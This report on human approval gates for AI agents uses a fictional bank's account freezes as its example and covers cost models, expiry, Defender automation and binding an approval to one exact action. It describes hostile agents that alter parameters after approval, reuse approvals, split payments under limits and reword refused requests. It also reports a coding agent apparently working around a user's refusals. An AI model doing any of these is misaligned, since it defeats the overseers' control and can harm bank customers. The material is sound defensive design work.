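An approver takes time, and a share *d* of *L* is lost while the request waits. She refuses a share *m* of the right freezes. She also refuses a share *s* of the wrong ones, which is her catch rate. (The letter *s* stood for something else in the previous section.) Her review costs *r*. With a gate, the proposal is worth

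*p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *d*)*L* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*C* − *r*.

The two cases below use invented numbers and value doing nothing at 0. In both, the approver refuses 5% of correct freezes and 80% of wrong ones, and each review costs £10.

In the first case, a fast-moving theft, Larkfield is 80% sure that an account is passing on stolen money. Freezing the account would save £5,000 if Larkfield is right and do £800 of harm if it is wrong. While the approval request waits for an answer, 30% of the money will leave.

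- Automatic freeze: 0.8 × 5,000 − 0.2 × 800 = £3,840
- Approval gate: 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 5,000 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 800 − 10 = £2,618

In the second case, the agent suspects that a thief has taken over a company's payroll account. It has only a 50% chance of being right. There is £20,000 at stake, but a wrong freeze would leave the staff unpaid and do £15,000 of harm. The next large payment isn't due until tomorrow, so waiting loses only 5%.

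- Automatic freeze: 0.5 × 20,000 − 0.5 × 15,000 = £2,500
- Approval gate: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 20,000 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 15,000 − 10 = £7,515

Delay is only part of the reason the gate loses in the theft case. Even an approver who answered instantly would bring the value to only £3,758, still below £3,840. She gives up £200 on average by refusing 5% of correct freezes and saves £128 by catching wrong ones. When the agent is usually right and a mistake does modest harm, an approver's own errors can outweigh the agent's errors she catches.

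The answer also depends on how sure the bank is. With the other numbers in the theft case unchanged, doing nothing is best when *p* is below about 5%, the gate is best from there to about 27%, and an automatic freeze is best above that. For the payroll account, the gate is best all the way from 14% to 86%. So a single confidence threshold for all accounts, such as "act automatically above 80%", would be wrong for one of these two customers. (This assumes that *m* and *s* stay the same as *p* changes, which is doubtful. Obvious cases are probably easier for the approver too.)

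Larkfield should estimate *p* by counting how many past proposals of the same kind turned out to be right, rather than rely on the agent's stated confidence. *C* is harder to estimate. The £800 might cover a late fee and a difficult weekend, but a tenant who is evicted over missed rent loses far more. In the theft case, waiting for a person's approval becomes better than freezing automatically once *C* passes roughly £8,400. If a bank counts only its own costs and not the customer's, its figure for *C* will favour automatic freezes almost every time.

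The same method can estimate the value of a second approver. Suppose either analyst can refuse the payroll freeze, their errors are independent, and finding the second analyst doubles the loss from waiting, to 10%. Together they catch 96% of wrong freezes and refuse almost 10% of right ones. The result is about £7,800, a modest gain over the £7,515 with one approver. If the second analyst just repeats the first one's judgement, the catch rate stays at 80% and the result falls to about £7,030, which is worse than with one approver.

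### Why a temporary hold can beat both

A wrong hold does much less harm than a wrong freeze, and a hold takes effect at once. Suppose a two-hour hold on an innocent customer does £50 of harm in the theft case, and a hold on the payroll account does £500. If the hold is enough by itself, perhaps because the victim's bank recalls the money before the hold ends, the bank placing the hold can replace *C* with these figures in the formula for automatic action. That gives £3,990 for the theft and £9,750 for the payroll account, better than either alternative.

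Usually, though, someone has to decide what happens when the hold ends. With *h* for the harm of a wrong hold, a hold followed by review is worth

*p*(1 − *m*)*L* − (1 − *p*)[*h* + (1 − *s*)*C*] − *r*.

The share *d* has gone, because the money can't leave while the approver thinks.

| Invented values, in pounds | Fast-moving theft | Payroll account |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic freeze | 3,840 | 2,500 |
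| Approval gate | 2,618 | 7,515 |
| Hold, then review | 3,748 | 7,740 |
| Hold that is enough by itself | 3,990 | 9,750 |

For the payroll account, holding first beats both alternatives. In the theft case, it recovers most of what the gate loses but falls £92 short of an automatic freeze, because the approver still refuses 5% of correct freezes. If she refused fewer than about 2.7%, holding first would do better than the automatic freeze. That seems achievable, since the hold gives her time to phone the customer or the victim's bank. Given how uncertain *C* is, a bank that prefers the hold even at 5% isn't making much of a mistake.

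The harm of a hold depends heavily on timing. Holding first is no longer worthwhile for the payroll account once *h* passes £950, and a hold placed an hour before the wages go out could easily do that much harm. The gate therefore needs data on when regular payments are due. A hold should also be narrow. Larkfield could stop outgoing transfers up to the disputed £4,800 and still allow card payments for groceries, much as Thai banks promised to suspend only the sum linked to the fraud.

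Other software can end a hold early. Microsoft warns that if a company runs a program that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account, the program could re-enable an account that Defender disabled while the attack is still under way. A team should find out what else can lift a hold before relying on it.

### When nobody answers

Every approval request should expire, because its evidence goes out of date. An agent that flags three odd transfers in the afternoon has a weaker case the next morning if the customer has since phoned to explain them. Elastic's approval step waits indefinitely unless the developer sets a limit. The example in Elastic's guide allows thirty minutes for the whole run, and the guide suggests fitting the limit to the action, with minutes for rerouting traffic during an outage and hours for planned maintenance.

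The action can also run late. If a laptop is offline when Defender tries to isolate it, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, according to trackr.live. By then a technician may have cleaned the laptop and returned it, and isolating it would interrupt someone's work for no reason. An expiry time should limit when an action can run as well as when it can be decided.

If nobody has answered a request, the gate should send it to another person before it expires. Larkfield might give the analyst on duty ten minutes, then notify a colleague, then notify a duty manager after another ten, and let the request expire at thirty. Each of them needs authority over the account and a way to see the evidence, because a duty manager with only a text message could do little more than guess.

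If none of the three responds, the gate needs a default. Elastic advises against ever treating silence as approval, which is right for a full freeze, because otherwise an understaffed night shift would approve every request just by not answering. That leaves refusal or a temporary hold as the default.

If nobody answers an approval request, the agent should treat it as refused when the action can't be undone, as with deleting data, when waiting would do little harm, or when even a temporary hold would do serious harm. The agent therefore shouldn't isolate the order server on weak evidence without approval, since an hour offline would do most of the harm, or place a hold on the payroll account just before payday. In these cases an analyst can review the request in the morning, and the bank or manufacturer will have lost little.

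If the reviewer doesn't respond, the agent should place a temporary hold when money is already moving and the hold would do little harm. In the theft case, treating no response as a refusal exposes the victim to an expected loss of £4,000, while a mistaken two-hour hold costs an innocent customer £50.

This default hold costs the bank little because it needs no staff, so managers may gradually stop worrying about unanswered requests. The hold must therefore end even if nobody has answered, and only a named person should be able to extend it. Some mules will get their money back as a result, but a hold that renewed itself would be a freeze that nobody approved. Larkfield should also count the requests that lapse, since a rising number means that it has too few approvers or too many requests.

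Automatic holds also weaken the case for employing a night analyst. Suppose that without one, 90% of the money in the theft case leaves before morning. The gate is then worth only £338, so an analyst who brings that share back down to 30% adds about £2,280 per case. With an automatic hold, the money stays in the account until morning, and the main drawback of having no night analyst is that innocent customers are held for longer. If that raises the harm of a wrong hold from £50 to £150, the night analyst adds only £20 per case. A small bank could reasonably choose automatic holds and an on-call analyst whom held customers can phone. Without that phone line, a wrong hold could leave someone stranded at a petrol station at midnight, and £150 is probably too low an estimate of that harm.

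When an action needs two approvers and only one is awake, Larkfield could let that approver freeze an account alone in an emergency, provided the freeze lapses after four hours unless a second approver confirms it. Elastic argues against placing the pause after the action, because the reviewer is then only asked to ratify what has already happened. That objection is fair when the freeze stays in place by default. Here, the freeze ends unless the second approver finds good enough evidence to continue it.

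### How security products divide the work

Security vendors have more experience deciding which actions should wait for a person than banks have with fraud agents, and Microsoft Defender is a well-documented example. Its automatic decisions come from detection software that Microsoft has tuned on many customers' data, so their accuracy is little guide to a new agent's, but it is still useful to study which actions Defender takes automatically and which it holds for approval.

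Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes five settings for removing malicious files and similar threats. Defender acts automatically under one setting and takes no automatic action under another. The other three require approval for every file, for files outside temporary folders, or only for files in core folders, such as those of the Windows operating system. A file's location is a crude but sensible measure of the harm from removing it by mistake, since losing a file that Windows needs can disable the computer and losing a temporary one rarely matters.

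Where every file needs approval, a pending request times out after seven days and counts as rejected. If nobody reviews the request, a malicious file stays where it is, and it may already have spread during that week. It would make more sense to quarantine the file at once and use the week to decide whether to delete it.

Microsoft originally made approval the default and later moved to full automation. A Microsoft employee posting as israelcohen (2021), in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, attributed the change to better detection, a new option to undo actions, and improved infrastructure. The post describes thousands of cases in which organisations using full automation contained threats while others stayed at risk waiting for approval. It also reports that organisations using full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed.

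That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because organisations chose their own settings, and those that chose full automation may have differed in other ways. It also counts removals but not mistakes, so it covers only the *L* side of the comparison, not *C*. Microsoft's page on automation levels gives the same 40% and attributes it to data from "the past year", though the number is at least five years old. The direction is still believable, because some removals that wait for approval will never happen.

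A separate feature, automatic attack disruption, responds to attacks in progress by isolating devices and disabling accounts. It can do this without a person's approval even at the "semi" level, where removing files may need approval. To exclude a group of devices, an administrator has to set that group to no automated response, which Microsoft discourages.

Microsoft defends this by saying it maintains a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions, based on production data. It defines confidence as the precision of its detectors, roughly the share of alarms that are real. If *p* really is 0.99, the case for acting automatically is very strong. With the approver and the delay from the theft case, approval would be worthwhile only if a wrong isolation did about 40 times as much harm as the attack. At a *p* of 0.9, the threshold would fall to about four times, and wrongly isolating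 an order server could plausibly do that much harm. The case for automatic action therefore depends heavily on whether the 99% holds for a particular company. As trackr.live points out, the figure is a standard for the detectors, not a false-positive rate for any one organisation, and Microsoft hasn't published such rates for the wider deployment. A company whose engineers routinely do things that look like an attack should expect lower precision.

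Microsoft also limits the damage when the detectors are wrong. In May 2026 it began previewing automatic isolation that applies only to workstations and ends by itself after a set period, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. An isolated workstation stays connected to Microsoft's security services, and staff can release it early. For critical machines such as domain controllers, the servers that check everyone's logins, Microsoft uses partial containment, which blocks the attacker's activity but keeps essential functions running.

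Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes software that can isolate a device automatically or wait for an administrator's approval. If it waits for approval, the isolation has an expiry period, after which the software asks the administrator again. This is a good way to keep a temporary measure from becoming permanent because people forgot about it.

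Vendors disagree about whether to exclude critical machines from response actions. Trend Micro recommends excluding them from certain actions, because isolating one could obstruct key operations. Microsoft cautions against exclusions, because they weaken protection. Both warnings are true, but partial containment avoids much of the conflict. Where a product doesn't offer it, an excluded machine needs an approver who can be reached at any hour. trackr.live suggests that the security team draw up the list of these machines with the rest of the business, whose work stops when a machine goes offline.

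NIST takes a middle position. It asks organisations to consider automatic containment for actions such as quarantining malware or moving an infected computer to an isolated network. It recommends more firmly that incident handlers be able to choose and carry out containment by hand, instead of the automatic measures or alongside them. It also suggests deciding in advance how long each measure should last. Its examples are a workaround that staff must remove within hours, one they remove within two weeks, and a permanent fix. A company could apply these periods to its four classes with little change.

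### How much time a bank has

The law affects *d* by limiting how long a bank can hold a payment. In most cases, the money must reach the recipient's account by the end of the business day after the order, according to RPC, the committee that reviews the UK government's impact assessments. Many transfers are much faster. The EU's rules on instant payments give a bank ten seconds, which is too short for a person to approve an action, so the bank must either act automatically or not act.

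Since 30 October 2024, a UK bank sending a payment has been able to delay it if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day and need more time to make enquiries, and the delay must be no longer than necessary. Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) puts the limit at three days after that next business day. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, gives the total as four business days. A payment ordered on a Monday could therefore wait until Friday.

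In effect, Parliament has let banks hold a payment temporarily, for a specified purpose and until a deadline. The bank has to tell the payer about the delay (notice to customers is discussed further under the bank's legal duties) and may have to compensate them. The UK government's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, in draft, extended the bank's liability to the consequences of a delay, whether or not the payment finally goes through. The bank therefore bears part of *h* itself, which should make it more careful about whose payments it holds.

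The power would have let the bank of the woman who paid the swindler delay her payment, because somebody else had deceived her. Larkfield, by contrast, suspects its own customer, who would be the payer of any transfer out of the mule account, so it would probably need another legal basis to hold that transfer. The receiving bank must normally make incoming money available at once, which the regulator's guidance has interpreted as within two hours, according to the law firm Freshfields. The regulator also consulted on when a bank may delay a suspicious incoming payment. Two hours is enough for an analyst to read a file and make a phone call if the agent raises the case when the money arrives, rather than when it starts to leave.

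### When automatic containment goes wrong

Automatic systems in banking have blocked the wrong people on a large scale, as the Bank of America case showed. Public accounts of security software wrongly isolating a company's machines seem much scarcer. Their scarcity is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because victims have little reason to publicise them and can often undo the damage within hours.

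CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a case from spring 2025 in which security analysts mistook a justified automatic containment for an attack. An employee entered a password on a phishing site, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. Nothing made it clear to the analysts that their own software had made these changes, so they thought an attacker was spreading through the network and called in the security leadership. Notifying the people on duty of every automatic action would probably have prevented most of the emergency.

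The same article describes *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a paper by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The paper argues that an attacker can deliberately trigger automatic containment to turn a company's defences against it. In a test network of 18 users, simulated attacks led Defender to disable all 18 accounts, including the local administrator's. The result comes from a small laboratory network, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed against a well-configured company. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should keep the feature on, because even minutes of delay can matter, and exclude particular users or devices where necessary.

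Each of those 18 actions could have looked reasonable by itself, but a cap on how many accounts the software may disable in an hour would have stopped the run partway. The administrator's account needed separate treatment even with a cap. Disabling an ordinary account is easy to undo only while someone can still re-enable it, so disabling the last working administrator account should be among the actions that need two approvers.

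## Tying an approval to one exact action

Requiring two approvers to disable an administrator's account helps only if the action that runs afterwards is the one they both saw. Not every system ensures this. Suppose Larkfield's analyst approves a 24-hour freeze on the suspected mule's account, and the software records her decision as "case 2291, approved". The case file also lists the accounts of the people who sent the money. If the agent then asks to freeze one of those accounts, or to freeze the suspected mule's account for 30 days, a program that only checks whether case 2291 has an approval will allow either request.

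An approval tied to a login session or a tool is looser still, since permission to use the freeze tool this afternoon covers every customer of the bank. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a report of released agent products that ran a different action from the one the user had approved. This can happen without an attacker, for example if the agent rereads the file after the approval and sends a different account number, or if a retry program rebuilds the request from data that has since changed. Parameter binding prevents this by limiting the approval to the request that the approver saw.

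### Dynamic linking in payments

European law already deals with this fault when customers make their own payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the rules for strong customer authentication, in which a customer proves who she is with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something she knows, something she has, or a physical trait such as a fingerprint. This produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once. Nobody should be able to forge a code or derive a new one from an old one.

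For remote payments, the regulation also requires dynamic linking, which has four conditions. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to that amount and payee, and the bank must accept only a code that corresponds to the original amount and payee. Any change to either must invalidate the code. So if a customer approves €50 for an electrician and malicious software then changes the payee, her code no longer works. The bank must also protect what she sees on the screen from alteration, from when the code is generated until it is used. These rules cover payments, not account freezes, but the conditions are easy to adapt by replacing the payee and the amount with the account and the duration of the freeze.

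The regulation doesn't prescribe a technique. Some customers have security devices with only number keys, which can't take the letters in an IBAN, the international format for account numbers. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, answered in *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* that the code may include a meaningful part of the IBAN or none of it, provided the four conditions still hold. EBA guidance also allows banks to compute the code somewhere other than the payer's device. A bank could, for instance, store the amount and payee next to the code and check them there.

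An approval gate can work this way too. If one program stores the request, collects the decision and runs the stored copy, a reference number is enough to link the decision to the request. A digest, a short fingerprint of the data, is useful when the request passes between systems or when an auditor wants proof that nobody has edited the stored copy since the approval.

For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. Read literally, that clause doesn't require the code to change if two payees' amounts are swapped. An analyst who approves freezes on forty mule accounts at once needs a stricter rule, under which the digest includes the type and duration of each account's freeze. A digest is the same length whether it covers one account or thousands, so it avoids the difficulty, raised in a question submitted to the EBA, of linking a code to thousands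 of IBANs.

### Binding the Larkfield freeze

When the agent proposes the freeze, the gate first writes the request in a fixed form, with the same fields and units every time. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents do, calls this a canonical action representation and says that requests with the same meaning should come out identical, whichever software the agent uses. Otherwise, "24 hours" and "1,440 minutes" would produce different digests, and the gate would refuse a freeze that the analyst had allowed. Simplifying too much is worse, because approval of one action could then permit another. For example, if the form rounded durations to whole days, a 24-hour freeze and a 30-hour freeze would have the same digest.

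The form has to include everything that affects what the account system does. If it left out the duration, the analyst's approval would cover a freeze of any length. Larkfield's form has six fields: the action, the account, the type of freeze, the duration, a reason code and the version of the case file that supports the request. The reason code is included because it determines which letter the customer receives and who may lift the freeze. The agent's written argument is left out, as it is in the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, because it doesn't change what happens to the account. The gate should reject a request with a missing field. It should also reject one with a field it doesn't recognise, because the account system might act on a value the analyst never saw.

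Next, the gate computes the request's digest, commonly with SHA-256, which turns a request of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit of the account number produces an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two requests with the same digest.

The digest alone doesn't prevent an approval from being reused. If the analyst lifts the freeze the next morning after seeing the motorbike's bill of sale, a repeat of the original request would have the same digest and still match her old approval. The gate therefore gives each request a unique number and an expiry time, perhaps thirty minutes away.

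The analyst then allows or refuses the request, and the gate records her decision together with the digest, the one-time number and the expiry. The digest doesn't prove that she made a decision, because any program with a copy of the request can compute it. The record therefore needs its own protection, such as a digital signature. In the gateway by Kodathala and colleagues, a passkey on the approver's phone signs the record. A passkey consists of a private key that stays on the device and a public key that anyone may hold. An auditor can use the public key to check a signature but not to create one. If the bank's systems shared a single secret instead, any system that could check an approval could also forge one.

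To carry out the freeze, the executing service loads the stored request, recomputes its digest and compares it with the signed one. It checks the signature, the analyst's authority and the expiry, marks the approval as used, and sends the stored request to the account system. The agent needs to supply at most a reference number at this stage. If it resends the parameters and they differ from the stored ones, the gate rejects them. The table shows two such changes, with letters in place of digests.

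| | Approved request | Account changed | Duration changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Freeze | Freeze | Freeze |
| Account | 20417733 | **20417738** | 20417733 |
| Type | Outgoing payments | Outgoing payments | Outgoing payments |
| Duration in minutes | 1,440 | 1,440 | **43,200** |
| Reason code | Suspected mule | Suspected mule | Suspected mule |
| Case version | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Digest | A | B | C |
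| Result | Runs once | Refused | Refused |

The comparison rejects harmless changes as well as harmful ones. A 12-hour freeze would also fail, although the analyst would presumably accept a shorter freeze than the one she approved. If she wants 12 hours, she can edit the request before approving it, and the gate then stores her version as a new request with its own digest. The original approval should normally stay valid after a mismatch, because otherwise a faulty program could cancel a justified freeze by sending a bad copy of the request. Someone should still investigate the mismatch, because it means a program is changing requests after approval.

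The executing service must check that an approval is unused and mark it as used in a single step, so that if two copies of the service pick up the same approval, only one succeeds. The service can also crash between marking the approval and freezing the account. When it restarts, it should check whether the account system already has a freeze with that request number. Retrying without this check would be harmless for most freezes but could pay a refund twice.

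A small mistake in the surrounding software can undo all this. TYPO3's *Fail-closed approval audit and turn binding*, a design record in the documentation of an open-source content management system, describes two such mistakes. The agent software compared digests on one approval screen but not in another part that also paused for approval. It also logged a warning and continued when it failed to save a record of the decision, so according to TYPO3 a destructive action could run with no record of who had approved it. The developers moved the check to the one place that every decision passes through, and the software now rejects any decision that arrives without the digest of what it displayed. At Larkfield, that place is the executing service, which should refuse to freeze an account if it can't store the approval.

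### Three published designs

OAuth is the standard behind the screens where users let an app read their calendar. Its ordinary permissions cover broad categories, but *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) added a way to request permission for something exact, such as a transfer of €123.50 to a named merchant's account. The server that grants permission must refuse requests with unknown, missing or invalid fields. It must also make the approved details available to the server that carries out the payment, so that server can enforce them. Larkfield could define its own request type for freezes with the six fields above.

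The standard leaves several parts of binding to whoever uses it. The permission granted may differ from the one requested, because the server can add details, such as the accounts the user picks on the consent screen. There is no standard way to compare two requests, since each bank decides what the fields mean. Lodderstedt and colleagues also warn that a request can pass through the user's browser, where the user could alter it, so an app that needs to prevent this has to sign the request or send it directly to the server. The standard also does not limit a permission to one use. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), an unadopted proposal by an author at Raiffeisen Bank International, addresses a different gap. It would let an app look up which details a server expects and receive a standard error when it supplies too few.

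Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is for agents that shop on a customer's behalf. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the customer sees the purchase on a trusted screen, then signs a "cart mandate", typically with a key held in hardware. They ran their binding attacks against Google's sample code, which rejected every one. Much of this is because the amount is a single whole number, with no second amount field that could be mistaken for it, and because the code identifies the merchant by an identifier instead of a display name, so a misleading name doesn't redirect the money. AP2 would need considerable adaptation for freezes, because it relies on the signature of the customer whose money is at stake, whereas an analyst who approves a freeze is signing for somebody else.

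Microsoft's design, described in decision record ADR 0030 of its Agent Governance Toolkit, is the closest to what Larkfield needs. According to Kodathala and colleagues, it computes a digest over the whole action, uses up each approval at execution, blocks the action when a check fails, and doesn't accept a language model's output where a person must decide. They rate it the strongest outside design they tested. It doesn't include the approver's own signature, and it leaves the approval screen to whoever installs it. An earlier record in the toolkit, *Keep policy evaluation deterministic and out of LLM control loops* (2026), also keeps models out of the policy check, on the grounds that a model is slower and may give different results from one run to the next.

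The tests of ADR 0030 also showed that the software writes decimal numbers as the programming language Python does, instead of following the published standard for fixed forms. Three of five sample decimals would have produced a different digest in a checker written in another language. The error makes valid approvals fail but doesn't let unapproved actions run. Still, a bank whose executing service used another language could find justified freezes rejected for no visible reason. Writing money in whole pence and time in whole minutes avoids the problem.

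Proposals for a common standard are still at an early stage. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards but hasn't adopted this one. Under the draft, whoever starts an action cannot approve it. A receipt would let an outsider confirm that an authorised person approved that exact action once, without contacting the systems of the organisation that took the action. That would suit a bank that has to justify a freeze to a regulator years later, when the software that handled it may be gone.

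### How well agent software binds approvals

Kodathala and colleagues define seven properties that an approval of an agent's action should have:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent can't read, forge, answer or reuse an approval |
| Effect binding | The action that runs has the digest that the approver's signature covers |
| Freshness and single use | Each approval has a one-time number and an expiry, and causes at most one action |
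| Trusted rendering | Trusted software builds the approver's screen from the request, and labels anything the agent wrote |
| Non-repudiation | An outsider can verify which digest the approver's device signed |
| Scope integrity | A standing permission covers only actions within the bounds the approver signed |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't obtain approval by sending many requests |

They then audited ten agent runtimes, the software that carries out an agent's steps and pauses it for approval. They ran nine of them with a stand-in for the model, so that a model's behaviour wouldn't affect the results, and examined the code of the tenth. Some products had more than one approval feature, so the results have twelve rows. They could measure binding in eight of these rows. Three passed, one passed partly and four failed. They didn't count it as a failure if an approver edited a request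 before allowing it, since that is a legitimate use.

OpenAI's agent kit passed because it ties each call to one set of parameters and rejects a resumed run whose parameters differ. The only others that passed were AutoGen's code-approval feature and a software kit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Google's kit rejected all five mismatched confirmations the researchers sent but didn't protect against someone who could alter its stored sessions. In LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and one feature of CrewAI, something other than the approver could change the action after approval, though the researchers rated the CrewAI gap low in severity.

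Eight rows are too few to estimate how common the fault is across the industry, and the audit left out closed products such as Claude Code and Cursor. Buyers can get more use from the audit by repeating its test. An earlier report had listed the Agno versions with this fault, and Kodathala and colleagues found it again in two later releases. Larkfield should therefore test the version it installs rather than trust a published list.

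Almost all the runtimes were weak at limiting an approval to a single use. In five rows, the only record that an approval had been used was in the saved run. If an operator restored an earlier copy of the run, the approved action could happen again. Restoring a saved copy is routine after a crash, so a bank could accidentally refreeze an account after the analyst had lifted the freeze. By the researchers' reading, no runtime produced a signed approval that an outsider could check. These findings cover the features as supplied. A bank can close most of these gaps, whichever runtime its agent uses, by storing requests in its own gate and running them from there.

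The same paper tests the effect of binding in 27,108 scripted trials on its own gateway, using nine modes, most of which left out particular protections. In some trials a hostile agent changed the parameters after approval, used an approval twice, or redirected a file location that the approver had already seen. All three attacks succeeded every time when an approval covered only the run or session, and failed every time when it covered the exact action. A one-time code, such as one from an authenticator app, did not stop changed parameters or a redirected file, because the code is not tied to any particular action. Dynamic linking removes the same weakness from payment codes.

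The result of 100% against 0% follows almost directly from the design, because a gate that runs only the stored request cannot run a changed one. The researchers themselves call the result expected. The trials mainly confirm that their code does what they intended.

The researchers also checked the design with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. They proved that an approval causes at most one action without relying on any of their three assumptions. To prove that a person approved the action that ran, they needed all three: that the approver decides from the trusted part of the screen, that nobody else can register the first key in her name, and that the page shows the same request that her device signs. The assumption about keys means that Larkfield's process for enrolling new approvers needs as much protection as the gate itself.

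The evidence has other limits. The paper is a preprint in which the authors test their own defence, and the hostile agent used one scripted technique per scenario, so a more flexible attacker might do better. The approvers were simulations and language models, which makes the results no guide to how often people catch a bad request. (The paper's experiments with approval screens come up in a later section.)

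The phone added no measurable protection either. A confirmation that trusted software displayed on the agent's own computer did equally well in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because of standing permissions. But the phone is meant to protect against an attacker who controls that computer's display, and no trial included such an attacker, so the phone's value remains untested. Larkfield's analysts probably already get much of the benefit by working on computers that the agent can't reach.

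Binding an approval to one action adds little processing time. The gateway took about 3.5 milliseconds to process a held request and about as long to verify an approval, not counting network delays. An analyst needs minutes, so this processing time has no effect on how much stolen money escapes.

### When the facts change before the action runs

Binding ensures that the system carries out the exact action the analyst approved, but it doesn't check whether her decision was sound. If she wrongly approves a freeze on the man who sold his motorbike, the digest still matches and the system freezes his account.

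A sound decision can also go out of date before the approval expires. Suppose the approver authorizes the freeze at 4.10 pm, the customer phones at 4.12 with the buyer's name and a bill of sale, and the executing service reaches the request at 4.15. The account, type and duration haven't changed, so the digest still matches. The same freeze can also do more harm than she expected, for instance if an employer schedules its payroll from the account in those five minutes.

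Larkfield's form includes the case version partly for this reason. The service can compare the version in the approved request with the current one, and return the request to the analyst if the file has changed. Applied to every change, though, this rule would block too much. Suppose new entries arrive at random, one every ten minutes on average, and a decision takes ten minutes. The chance that the file stays unchanged is then only about 37%, so nearly two thirds of approvals would be void before anyone could use them. If only important changes count, and these arrive once every five hours on average, about 3% of approvals would be void. (The rates are invented, but a busy fraud case can easily collect an entry every ten minutes when an agent is writing to it.)

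The bank therefore has to decide in advance which changes make an approval lapse. A sensible list for a mule case includes any contact from the customer, a withdrawn victim report, a change in who holds the account, and a large payment that has become due. The agent shouldn't decide what counts, because a misled agent might dismiss the customer's call as unimportant, or keep an account open by adding notes that make each approval to freeze it lapse.

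*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), an individual's proposal for a standard, treats this check as a separate decision about whether a specific action, with specific values, may run now. That decision can depend on conditions that change after approval, such as how much of a budget has been spent or whether a switch that stops all agents is on, so a person's approval would be necessary but not sufficient.

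Even a last-moment check leaves a gap, because something can change before the freeze. Larkfield can close this gap for facts in the account system by sending one command that freezes the account only if its status and holder still match what the analyst saw. Call notes are probably stored in a different system, so they will still have a gap of about a second. That gap is a much smaller risk than never checking. If the check fails during a fast-moving theft, the service can place a temporary hold while the analyst looks again.

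### What a refusal covers

Binding limits an approval to one exact action, as the bank wants, but it also limits a refusal to that action, which the bank may not want. If the analyst refuses a 24-hour freeze on outgoing payments, the agent can propose a 23-hour one, or a block on each of the customer's payments in turn. Each request has its own digest, so the gate treats it as new, although the customer would hardly notice the difference. At the manufacturer, an agent that isn't allowed to isolate the order server might propose blocking all the server's traffic at the firewall, which would stop orders just as completely.

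The best evidence on this comes from coding agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while using it to fix a program. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt it had got around the refusals. The researchers point out that an agent that continues after a refusal hasn't necessarily broken a rule, because it may have found an acceptable alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had.

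This is one person's recollection, with no log to confirm it. The survey didn't measure how common the experience is, because the researchers dropped their question about unexpected behaviour after a pre-test. Even if such cases are rare, a refusal can be ambiguous. A person who refuses to let an agent open a password file may be objecting only to opening that file, or to any use of the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let people refuse either a single action or the whole approach.

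For Larkfield, that could mean two refusal buttons. One would reject this freeze but let the agent propose something milder. The other would rule out any restriction on the account based on the present evidence. To enforce the broader refusal, the bank would need to group its actions by their effect on the customer. Freezes, holds, blocks and high-risk labels that stop payments would form one group. The grouping will miss some equivalents, but even a rough one would catch most attempts to get the same result through a different request.

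A refusal also has to hold across analysts. The IETF draft makes a refused authorisation permanently unusable, but that doesn't prevent the agent from sending a new request to another analyst. Suppose each analyst wrongly approves 20% of bad freezes, and the agent can ask up to three analysts. If their errors are independent, the chance that a bad freeze is approved rises from 20% to 49%. The gate should send a repeated request back to the analyst who refused it, or at least show the next analyst the earlier refusal and the reason.

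The broader refusal shouldn't be permanent, though, or a mule who got through one review would be safe from then on. Larkfield could tie it to the case version, using the same list of important changes as for approvals. The agent could then propose a freeze again after a second victim's report, but not by rewriting its argument from the same three transfers.

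## Setting limits on amounts, counts and standing permissions

An exact approval controls only the requests that reach an approver. Larkfield's agent can decline card payments and place two-hour holds without asking, because one mistake does little harm, but a thousand in a night would do a lot. An attacker can also split a large transfer into payments too small to need approval. Kodathala and colleagues scripted a hostile agent that moved $500 this way, in ten payments of $50. The attack worked in every trial when the gate checked each payment separately, and in none when the gate also limited the total over ten minutes.

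### Who may authorise what

Banks already limit their staff with a table of delegated authority, which lists who may authorise what, and up to what amount. In the *Delegation of Powers* of Repco Bank, an Indian lender, the chief general manager may approve loans of up to 50 million rupees, the managing director up to 75 million, a credit committee up to 200 million and a board committee up to 300 million. The full board decides on larger loans.

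Tables for payments often require a second signature. The sample table in *Authorization Levels and Groups*, from Security Bank in the Philippines, requires two signatories for every payment and more senior ones for larger payments. Its bands are up to 100,000 pesos, 101,000 to 500,000, and 501,000 upwards, so a payment of 100,500 pesos falls into none of them. A clerk would ask somebody what to do, but a gate needs a rule that sends requests matching no row to a person.

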